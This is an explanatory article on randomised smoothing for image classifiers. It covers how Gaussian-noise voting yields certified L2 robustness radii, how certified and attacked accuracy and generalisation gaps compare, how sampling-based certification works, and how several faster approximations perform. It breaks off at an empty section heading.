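# How randomised smoothing trains certifiably robust classifiers, and how well they generalise

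## Robust accuracy, certificates and generalisation gaps

Randomised smoothing is a way of building classifiers, mostly image classifiers, whose answers provably stay the same under small changes to the input. It runs an ordinary neural network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the class that comes out most often. The larger that class's share, the larger the change that provably cannot alter the answer. Networks trained only on clean images tend to do badly on noisy ones, so smoothing usually also involves training the network on noisy images.

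The best-known alternative to randomised smoothing is adversarial training, which trains a network on images deliberately altered to cause errors but gives no proof that the network is robust. Comparing the two methods takes care because researchers usually report a different kind of accuracy for each, and they use "generalisation gap" in two senses.

### Small changes and how to measure them

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those numbers, chosen to make the classifier go wrong. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the usual definition, in which an altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ when the distance between them is at most some small $\varepsilon$ and the classifier $f$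 gives a different answer, so $f(x') \neq f(x)$. The paper illustrates this with a widely reprinted photograph of a panda, which the network labels a gibbon after the addition of noise too faint for a person to notice.

"Distance" here usually means either L2 or L-infinity distance. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number. The L-infinity distance is the size of the largest single change. Under an L2 limit, an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over many, while under an L-infinity limit they can alter every pixel, but none of them by much.

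Papers usually rescale brightness from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, so perturbation limits often appear as fractions such as 8/255. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation of L2 length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. A guarantee at radius 1.0 must therefore cover both a single black pixel turning white and a slight change in brightness across many pixels.

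Most of the experiments use two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat and truck. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Networks typically take in these photographs at 224 by 224 pixels.

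A radius means very little without its norm and dataset. An L2 change of 1.0, spread evenly, moves every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by between four and five levels, but every pixel value in an ImageNet image by less than one. There is also no simple conversion between L2 and L-infinity distances. A common L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, and a perturbation that changes every pixel value by that much has an L2 length of about 1.7.

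The norm and the radius are part of the *threat model*, which states what the attacker can do and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, requires a precise account of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. In a white-box attack, the attacker also has the network's weights. Any threat model built on a norm leaves out some attacks. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can fool a classifier even though no person would misread the sign, but they change the image by far more than the small distances considered here.

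### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written $\theta$, to make the loss small on average over the training images, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the output is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss anywhere near it. For training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the objective is

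$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum represents an attack, which keeps the network fixed and looks for the perturbation $\delta_i$, no longer than $\varepsilon$, that makes the loss largest. The outer minimum represents training, which changes the weights to make this worst loss small. If one could solve the inner problem exactly and the answer were small enough, no allowed perturbation would fool the network on that image. An exact solution is out of reach for networks of realistic size because the loss has many separate peaks around each image, so Mądry and colleagues searched for a high peak with projected gradient descent (PGD).

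Their CIFAR-10 settings are an L-infinity limit of 8 levels and a step of 2. The search starts at a random point within the limit. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the loss, and then moves every number 2 levels in the direction that increases it. Any number now more than 8 levels from its original value is then projected back to exactly 8 levels away. For example, if a number began at 120, is now at 127 and has a positive gradient, the step takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. Under an L2 limit, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it grows longer than $\varepsilon$.

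Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps for each training image, then updated the weights as usual on the perturbed image with its original label. This requires about eight gradient computations per image, compared with one in ordinary training.

The evidence that adversarial training with PGD solves the min-max problem is experimental. Under Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss, but the theorem's conditions fail here because the networks are not smooth functions and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around a handful of images, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. These results are decent evidence, but the search could still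 be missing a rare, much worse perturbation.

### Why attacks overstate robustness and certificates understate it

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed images that a classifier labels correctly. *True robust accuracy* at radius $r$ is the share that it still labels correctly under every perturbation of length up to $r$. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that computing true robust accuracy exactly for a deep network is an NP-complete problem. Exact methods have struggled to scale to modern networks, so in practice people use upper or lower bounds.

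*Attacked accuracy* is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The tester runs a specific attack on every image and counts the images that the classifier still gets right. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, because the harmful perturbation can be inspected. The count therefore includes every truly robust image and perhaps some fragile ones that a better attack would break.

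The robust accuracy measured for a network depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 against an L-infinity limit of 8 pixel levels, and its clean accuracy was 87.3%. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step gradient attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. When the seven-step attack was computed on a different network with ordinary training and the perturbations were transferred, accuracy was still 86.0%.

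Accuracy under attack therefore depends on which attack was used and when the model was tested. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for adversarial defences, warns that an attack with a badly chosen step size or too few iterations can make a model look more robust than it is. Defences judged by whether they survive attacks are called *empirical* defences, and Cohen and colleagues recount that stronger attacks later broke many of them. Adversarial training has held up better than most, but it is still an empirical defence.

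*Certified accuracy* is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. A certified defence includes a procedure that gives each image a certified radius, a distance within which the classifier's prediction provably cannot change. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Correctness is required because a classifier that labelled every image "cat" would have perfectly stable predictions. Mangal and colleagues call a certifier sound if it never certifies a prediction that some allowed perturbation could change, and incomplete if it sometimes fails to certify a stable prediction. A sound but incomplete certifier therefore counts only robust images but misses some of them.

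For one classifier, one set of images, one norm and one radius, then,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy} \;\le\; \text{clean accuracy}.$$

The gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy can be wide. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, measured both bounds for a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.1%. For the lower bound, they certified the network without smoothing, by building its layers so that its output cannot change much faster than its input, which directly gives a certified radius. For the upper bound, they used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

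| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Width of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

At the largest radius, more than a fifth of the images are neither certified as robust nor successfully attacked by AutoAttack. Better attacks could lower the accuracy under attack, and better proofs could raise the certified accuracy, without any change to the network.

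Comparing a smoothed classifier's certified accuracy with an adversarially trained network's attacked accuracy can be misleading, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy and attacked accuracy is an upper bound. If the smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% and the adversarially trained network has an attacked accuracy of 60% at the same radius, either could be more robust.

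Smoothing's certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which returns the majority answer over noisy copies of the input, so an attack on the underlying network alone gives no upper bound on the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy. The certificate also relies on random sampling. Cohen and colleagues accept a chance of at most 0.1% per image that the stated radius is wrong, so they call their figures approximate certified accuracies. They judge the difference from a strict lower bound to be negligible.

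### Generalisation gaps

A network can do well on the images it trained on and worse on new ones. The *generalisation gap* is training accuracy minus test accuracy, and it can be measured for clean, attacked and certified accuracy. Theorists define the gap using loss instead. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) defines the robust generalisation gap as the expected worst-case loss on fresh data minus the average worst-case loss on the training set. The order of subtraction is reversed because a higher loss means worse performance.

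The attacked and certified gaps are less reliable than the clean one. An attacked gap is the difference between two upper bounds, and a certified gap the difference between two lower bounds, so neither is itself a bound on the gap in true robust accuracy. A stronger attack might lower the training figure more than the test figure, or the other way round. The certified gap is also slow to measure for smoothing. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, so the full training set would take almost nine days. The attacked gap also depends on when it is measured, because attacked test accuracy can get worse late in adversarial training while attacked training accuracy keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) call this "robust overfitting" in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

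A small generalisation gap is easy to mistake for a good result. The following example uses invented certified accuracies for two models at the same radius.

| Invented model | Training | Test | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 39% | 2 points |
| B | 85% | 52% | 33 points |

Model A generalises almost perfectly, in the sense that its training accuracy is close to its test accuracy. Model B is still 13 points more accurate on new images. Anything that stops a network from fitting its training data will tend to shrink the gap between training and test accuracy, and it may do so without improving test accuracy.

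Xiao and colleagues report a more extreme case from real networks. They trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and adversarially, then attacked both networks with PGD at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The ordinary network failed on every training and test image, so its attacked gap was zero. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.98% of the training images and 41.08% of the test images under attack, which makes it the better network despite its attacked gap of 58.90 points.

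Some papers use "generalisation gap" to mean something else. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) study the cross generalisation gap, which is the loss of a robust model on unperturbed test data minus the loss of a standard model on the same data. They prove that for simple Gaussian data and a strong enough attacker, this gap grows with every added training example. The theorem doesn't show that more data worsens overfitting, because the gap doesn't compare training and test performance. When the difference between the two models is measured in accuracy, a clearer name is the *clean-accuracy drop*, meaning how much clean test accuracy a robust method loses compared with ordinary training. For the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the drop was 7.9 points, from 95.2% to 87.3%.

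Test accuracy is training accuracy minus the generalisation gap, so any drop in clean test accuracy equals the drop in clean training accuracy plus the increase in the clean gap. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, both networks labelled all the clean training images correctly, so training accuracy did not drop. The clean gap rose from 10.45 to 26.34 points, and the whole 15.89-point drop in test accuracy came from poorer generalisation. A method that lowers training accuracy could cause the same drop in test accuracy without increasing the gap.

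## How averaging over noise gives a guarantee

The ordinary network in randomised smoothing is the *base classifier* $f$, and its most frequent answer on noisy copies of an image defines the *smoothed classifier* $g$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+z)=c\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $z$ contains one independent Gaussian random number for each number in the image, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the *noise level*. The *top-class probability* $p_A$ is the probability that $f$ returns its most frequent class, A, on a noisy copy of $x$, and $p_B$ is the probability that it returns the runner-up, B.

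A guarantee is possible because an attacker can change the image but not the noise added to it. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud of points around $x$, and adding $\delta$ to the image shifts the whole cloud by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the original and shifted clouds largely overlap, so $f$ receives much the same mixture of inputs and its votes cannot change much. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a perturbation of length 0.5, the clouds share about 62% of their probability. This holds for any $f$, so smoothing works with networks of any size or design.

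### Three bounds on the radius

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, turned this idea into a certificate. Differential privacy is a standard for computing statistics from a database without revealing much about any one record. It requires enough randomness in the computation that changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Formally, a randomised computation $M$ is private if, for any two neighbouring inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any set of outputs $S$,

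$$P(M(x)\in S) \le e^{\kappa}\, P(M(x')\in S) + \tau,$$

where small values of $\kappa$ and $\tau$ mean strong privacy. (The usual letters are $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, which already have other meanings here.) "Neighbouring" can mean within a chosen L2 distance.

Applied to the votes, the inequality limits how far a perturbation can move them. Class A's probability cannot fall below $(p_A-\tau)/e^{\kappa}$, and class B's cannot rise above $e^{\kappa}p_B+\tau$. The prediction is therefore safe whenever the first number is larger than the second, which rearranges to

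$$p_A > e^{2\kappa} p_B + (1+e^{\kappa})\,\tau.$$

This was enough to certify a network on ImageNet, which earlier certified defences could not handle, but the radius is small. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the best choice of $\kappa$ and $\tau$ certifies a radius of about 0.20 under the standard rule for how much Gaussian noise a given level of privacy needs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, got a larger radius by replacing differential privacy with Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, indexed by an order $q>1$. Their argument has two parts. Changing the winning class requires the distribution of votes to move by at least some minimum divergence, which depends on $p_A$ and $p_B$. Shifting the Gaussian cloud by $\delta$ creates a divergence of only $q\|\delta\|^2/2\sigma^2$,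 and running the noisy images through $f$ cannot increase it. Any perturbation too short to reach the minimum is harmless, which gives a certified radius $L$ with

$$L^2 = \sup_{q>1}\; -\frac{2\sigma^2}{q}\log\!\left(1-p_A-p_B+2\Big(\tfrac12\big(p_A^{1-q}+p_B^{1-q}\big)\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}\right).$$

In the same example this comes to about 0.52.

Both arguments first compress the difference between the two clouds into one or two numbers, and then bound the votes using only those numbers. Some information gets lost on the way. Cohen and colleagues skipped the compression and worked out exactly how badly the votes could change. Their radius is

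$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

and the prediction of $g$ is constant for every perturbation shorter than $R$. Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian random number falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.999)\approx3.09$. The example now gives 0.64, more than three times the radius from differential privacy, for the same network and the same noise.

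### Proof for two classes

With only two classes, A wins at $x+\delta$ if $f$ labels more than half of the noisy copies of $x+\delta$ as A. All we know about $f$ is that it labels a share $p_A > 1/2$ of the noisy copies of $x$ as A. So we look for the classifier that fits this fact but labels the smallest share of the noisy copies of $x+\delta$ as A. If A still wins for that classifier, it wins for every classifier that fits this fact, including $f$.

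Think of $f$ as marking out a region of the space of images, the points it labels A. The original cloud puts probability $p_A$ on this region, and we want to know how little the shifted cloud could put on it. At any point $u$, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original cloud is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(u-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $u$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$, and it grows in that direction. Points on the opposite side of $x$ from the shift have a low ratio because they count for much less in the shifted cloud than in the original one.

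The worst region therefore takes in the points with the lowest ratio first and stops once the original cloud gives it probability $p_A$. The result is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$:

$$\big\{u : \delta\cdot(u-x) \le \sigma\|\delta\|\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\big\}.$$

A classifier with a flat boundary is a linear classifier. No other region with the same $p_A$ does worse. Let $t$ be the value of the ratio on the flat boundary. Any other region must leave out some probability $m$ from inside the boundary and add the same probability from outside, both measured under the original cloud. Under the shifted cloud, the part left out has probability at most $tm$ and the part added has probability at least $tm$, so the swap cannot reduce A's votes at $x+\delta$. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

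It remains to count A's votes in the worst case. Only the component of the noise along $\delta$ matters, and it is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The boundary lies at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$, and so at $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|$ from $x+\delta$. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives the probability that a noisy copy of $x+\delta$ stays on A's side:

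$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is more than one half exactly when the expression in brackets is positive, that is, when $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. So the certified radius for two classes is $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

With more than two classes, the same argument also limits how far class B's probability can rise. The worst-case region for B lies on the opposite side from A's, and B's probability can reach at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Setting the lowest possible vote for A equal to the highest possible vote for B gives the general formula for the certified radius. This radius can be much larger than the two-class one when the remaining votes are spread over several classes. If A has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the general radius is $0.77\sigma$, compared with $0.25\sigma$ if a single rival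 had the other 40%.

### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about $f$. For any perturbation longer than $R$, there is a base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ at $x$ whose smoothed version predicts a different class after the perturbation. In the two-class case, this base classifier is the linear one from the proof.

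Tightness in this sense concerns the worst possible base classifier, and a real network may be much more robust than its certificate. For a two-class linear classifier, the certificate is exact, because smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged and $R$ equals the distance to the boundary. In contrast, Cohen and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional classifier that returns class 1 everywhere except on an interval around zero. With $\sigma=1$ and an interval from about $-0.61$ to $0.61$, class 1 gets 54% of the votes at zero, so the certified radius there is only 0.1. But class 1 also gets a majority at every other point, so no perturbation changes the smoothed prediction. Certifying a larger radius would require information beyond the votes at a single point.

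There is an equivalent way to put the theorem. For each class $c$, define the score

$$s_c(x) = \Phi^{-1}\big(P(f(x+z)=c)\big).$$

This score is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz, so moving the image by a distance $d$ changes the score by at most $d/\sigma$. The base classifier can jump from one class to another between neighbouring points, but averaging over noise limits how steeply the score can change. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to give a shorter proof of the same radius. Class A's score starts $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ above class B's, and a perturbation of length $d$ can reduce that gap by at most $2d/\sigma$, so class A still has the higher score as long as $d<R$.

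The theorem holds for any $f$, but it guarantees the correct label within a useful radius only if $f$ usually classifies noisy images correctly. Practitioners therefore train $f$ on images with added noise.

### Estimating the votes

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use one procedure to make predictions and another to certify them.

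PREDICT runs $f$ on $n$ noisy copies and counts the votes for the two leading classes. It then runs a two-sided binomial test of the hypothesis that each of these votes was equally likely to go to either class. If the p-value is at most $\alpha$, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. The probability of returning a class other than $g(x)$ is at most $\alpha$. With 100 copies, $\alpha=0.001$ and every vote going to one of two classes, PREDICT returns the leading class at a split of 67 to 33 but abstains at 66 to 34.

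Prediction takes fairly little compute. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 noisy copies, abstained on 12% of images and labelled 65% correctly. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1% and labelled 69% correctly. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on images that $g$ gets wrong. An attacker can still exploit abstention with a perturbation just inside the certified radius. This may leave class A only barely ahead, and PREDICT will then often abstain even though $g$'s prediction has not changed.

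CERTIFY needs a reliable lower bound on $p_A$, so it uses many more samples:

1. Run $f$ on $n_0=100$ noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run $f$ on $n=100{,}000$ fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ on the candidate's true probability that holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
4. If $\underline{p_A}>1/2$, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

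The fresh copies matter because a class picked for its lead in one sample tends to have an inflated share there. If the first 100 votes produce the wrong candidate, that class will normally fall short of a majority in the later votes and CERTIFY will abstain. CERTIFY uses the two-class formula even on datasets with many classes, counting all the remaining votes as one class. The guarantee still holds, and Cohen and colleagues found that the certified radius shrinks only slightly because most of the remaining votes usually go to one class.

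The lower bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the candidate received $k$ of the $n$ votes, the bound is the value of $p$ at which the probability of $k$ or more votes is $\alpha$. The table gives some results for $\sigma=0.5$, $n=100{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.001$.

| Votes for the candidate | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius | Radius if the vote share were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
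| 50,400 | 49.9% | abstains | 0.01 |
| 60,000 | 59.5% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 90,000 | 89.7% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 99,900 | 99.87% | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 | unlimited |

For 90,000 votes, sampling error costs only 0.01 of radius. For a unanimous vote, it is the only thing limiting the radius. Even if $f$ returned the same class on every possible input, 100,000 agreeing votes could not rule out a small probability of disagreement. The bound solves $p^n=\alpha$, so the largest radius that CERTIFY can ever return is

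$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big),$$

or about $3.8\sigma$ with the usual settings. More samples raise this ceiling very slowly.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius ($\alpha=0.001$) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.20\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.81\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | $4.35\sigma$ |

Ten times the computation raises the ceiling on the certified radius by roughly $0.5\sigma$. Cutting the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers it only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.64\sigma$. Published results show the ceiling as a sudden drop in certified accuracy. At $\sigma=0.25$ the ceiling is 0.95, and Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 25% at radius 0.75 to zero at radius 1.0. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

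The vote share must also be a share of *all* the noisy copies. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that discarding copies on which the network is unsure and applying the formula to the rest can certify a false radius. The share of copies kept changes as the image changes, and the proof does not cover this. In their one-dimensional example with $\sigma=1$, the leading class has 57.6% of the remaining votes, which would give a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.1. If the discarded copies stay in the denominator, the two classes have 18.4% and 13.6% of all votes, and the general formula gives the correct radius of 0.1.

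### Cutting the cost

In 2019, certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that speed, one graphics card would take about 64 days to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 test images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), Lin, Mazumder and colleagues used newer hardware but still needed 9.8 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 123.5 seconds on ImageNet, where they used a different network.

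Whether a faster method is acceptable depends partly on what kind of guarantee it keeps. CERTIFY's guarantee holds *per input*. For any image, even one an attacker has chosen, the probability of reporting too large a radius is at most $\alpha$, and an error can come only from an unlucky draw of noise samples. A guarantee *on average* limits the share of errors over many images from some source, so a method with only this guarantee can be wrong about a particular image every time.

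The conservative way to save time is to stop sampling once the votes are clear, using confidence bounds that allow for early stopping. This keeps the guarantee for each input. Lin and colleagues timed one such method, published by Voracek in 2024, at 1.2 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy as standard smoothing.

Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, avoids the noisy runs altogether. It runs the network once on the clean image and uses derivatives to approximate how noise would change the network's internal features, as if the network were linear around that image. The result is an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores, which the method converts into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one. Drawing 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet takes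 far less computation than running the network 100,000 times. The method then counts votes among the samples and applies the usual lower bound and radius formula. It takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi, it cut the time for one small network from 691 seconds to 1.4.

Lin and colleagues' proof doesn't establish a formal guarantee for $g$, either per input or on average, although they describe the result as one. The lower bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. Their theorem limits the error from converting the Gaussian to a Dirichlet, but only approximately and for small variances, and it leaves out the error from treating the network as linear. That error could be large, since at $\sigma=0.5$ the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about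 28.

Their own results suggest that the approximation fails badly. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports a certified accuracy of 75.2% at radius 1.0 for CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, with $\sigma=0.5$. A radius of 1.0 requires the network to give the right class on at least 97.7% of noisy copies. But when Lin and colleagues ran standard smoothing on a network trained without noise, they found a certifiable majority for the right class on only 8.4% of images. If the two networks are the same or similar, the fast method's radii do not hold for $g$ on about two-thirds of the test images.

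In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) also replace the noisy runs with an approximation, but they measure its error. They train a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a clean image the vote shares that sampling would produce. They then compare its predictions with sampled vote shares on held-out images and choose an offset at least as large as most of its overestimates. For a new image, they subtract the offset from the surrogate's top predicted share and put the result into the radius formula, so certification takes a single run of the surrogate.

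The method's certified accuracy at radius zero was within 0.84 percentage points of that of standard smoothing with 10,000 samples on all four datasets that Park and colleagues tried. Preparing the training data and the surrogate takes a lot of computation, so the method saves computation overall only after about 50,000 to 100,000 images.

RRISE's guarantee holds only on average over images from the same source as the held-out ones. In the main comparison, Park and colleagues allow a total failure probability of 25%, compared with 0.1% in the work of Cohen and colleagues. They gave the standard method the same 25% to keep the comparison fair, and also tested stricter settings, down to 1%. Even at the same percentage, the two methods fail differently. Repeating CERTIFY with fresh noise would usually reveal an unlucky result, but the surrogate gives the same answer each time, so an image with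 an inflated radius keeps it. The guarantee also may not cover an attacker's images, which need not resemble the held-out ones.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes proxy certificates, which do allow for an attacker. The user fixes a radius in advance, and the method only approves or rejects each image. In the main version, the proxy runs the network on one noisy copy of the image and approves the image if the predicted class's score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, Zargarbashi and colleagues run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and check how often the proxy approves an image that the full certificate rejects.

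Zargarbashi and colleagues then use the smoothing bound to extend this error rate to perturbed images. With $\sigma=0.5$, an event with a 2.7% probability on clean images can rise to at most 5% after a perturbation of length 0.14. So if the proxy's error rate on clean images stays below 2.7%, an attacker can change the prediction and still have the proxy accept it for at most 5% of images on average. Only the original images, before any attack, need to come from the same source as the calibration images. The 5% limit is still an average, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the error rate can be higher for some classes.

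The allowance for attacks reduces the share of images approved, and the reduction grows with the radius. At radius 0.5, the permitted error rate on clean images falls to 0.4%, so the threshold must be much stricter. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, the proxy approved 56.1% of images at radius 0.14, against 70.1% for standard smoothing, but only 29.0% against 54.7% at radius 0.5. The proxy cuts the number of network runs per image from 2,000 to 51, because approval takes one run instead of 1,950 and both methods need another 50 to find the majority class. Users who want to approve more images can run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects. At radius 0.14, this approved 72.4% of images with an average of 829 runs each, though the guarantee still holds only on average because the total includes images approved by the proxy alone.

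## Training the base classifier on noisy inputs

In noise training, the network sees a noisy copy of each training image instead of the image itself. Cohen and colleagues took the procedure from Lecuyer and colleagues. After choosing a training noise level $\sigma$, they repeat four steps for each batch of labelled images:

1. Draw fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every number in every image.
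2. Add the noise and keep the original labels.
3. Run the network on the noisy images and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss.

If $F_y(u)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $y$ on input $u$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log F_{y_i}(x_i+z)\big], \qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

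Training on noisy inputs with one noise draw per image takes about as much compute as ordinary training and far less than adversarial training. Some researchers average the loss over $m$ draws per image. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives $m=4$ as the standard setting for leading methods on CIFAR-10. Averaging leaves the objective unchanged and makes each update less random, but takes about $m$ times as much compute.

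The noise has to be added before the images are standardised. Networks usually receive images that have been standardised by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues add the noise first, so that $\sigma$ and the certified radius both refer to the original 0–1 brightness scale. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ added after standardising would amount to only about 0.1 on that scale.

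### Why smoothing an ordinary network fails

The certificate holds for any base classifier, but it is of little use when the wrong class wins the vote, which usually happens with an ordinary network. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) put a denoising network in front of an existing classifier instead of retraining it. As a baseline, they smoothed the classifier without the denoiser, and they compared the results with those of noise-trained networks.

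| Dataset | L2 radius | Certified accuracy, ordinary training | Certified accuracy, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 7% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 3% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 21% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 4% | 52% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0% | 39% |

Even without an attacker, the smoothed ordinary network was right on only 9% to 16% of CIFAR-10 images, about what guessing would achieve.

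Cohen and colleagues attribute the failure to the distance between noisy and clean images. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical L2 length of $0.5\sqrt{3072}\approx 28$, and nearly every draw falls between 26.5 and 29. Almost no noisy copies are therefore close to the original image, even though zero is the most likely value for each number in the noise. An ordinary network isn't trained on images like these, so its training data doesn't determine how it will label them.

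Noise training can only help if the noise leaves the class recognisable, and how much noise is tolerable depends on the image's resolution. Cohen and colleagues prove this by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels, which halves the standard deviation of the noise. A classifier that works at noise level $\sigma$ on small images can therefore work at $2\sigma$ on images twice as wide and twice as high. The certified radius also doubles, but it doesn't cover a larger visible change, because the same change in brightness applied to four times as many pixels has twice the L2 length.

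Lin and colleagues object that noise training makes the certificate depend on how the network was trained, and they designed their fast approximation to work without noise training. They report that it certifies slightly fewer images on a noise-trained network than on an ordinary one. Sampling the real votes certifies far more images on the noise-trained network, which is another sign that the approximation does not track those votes.

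### What the loss optimises

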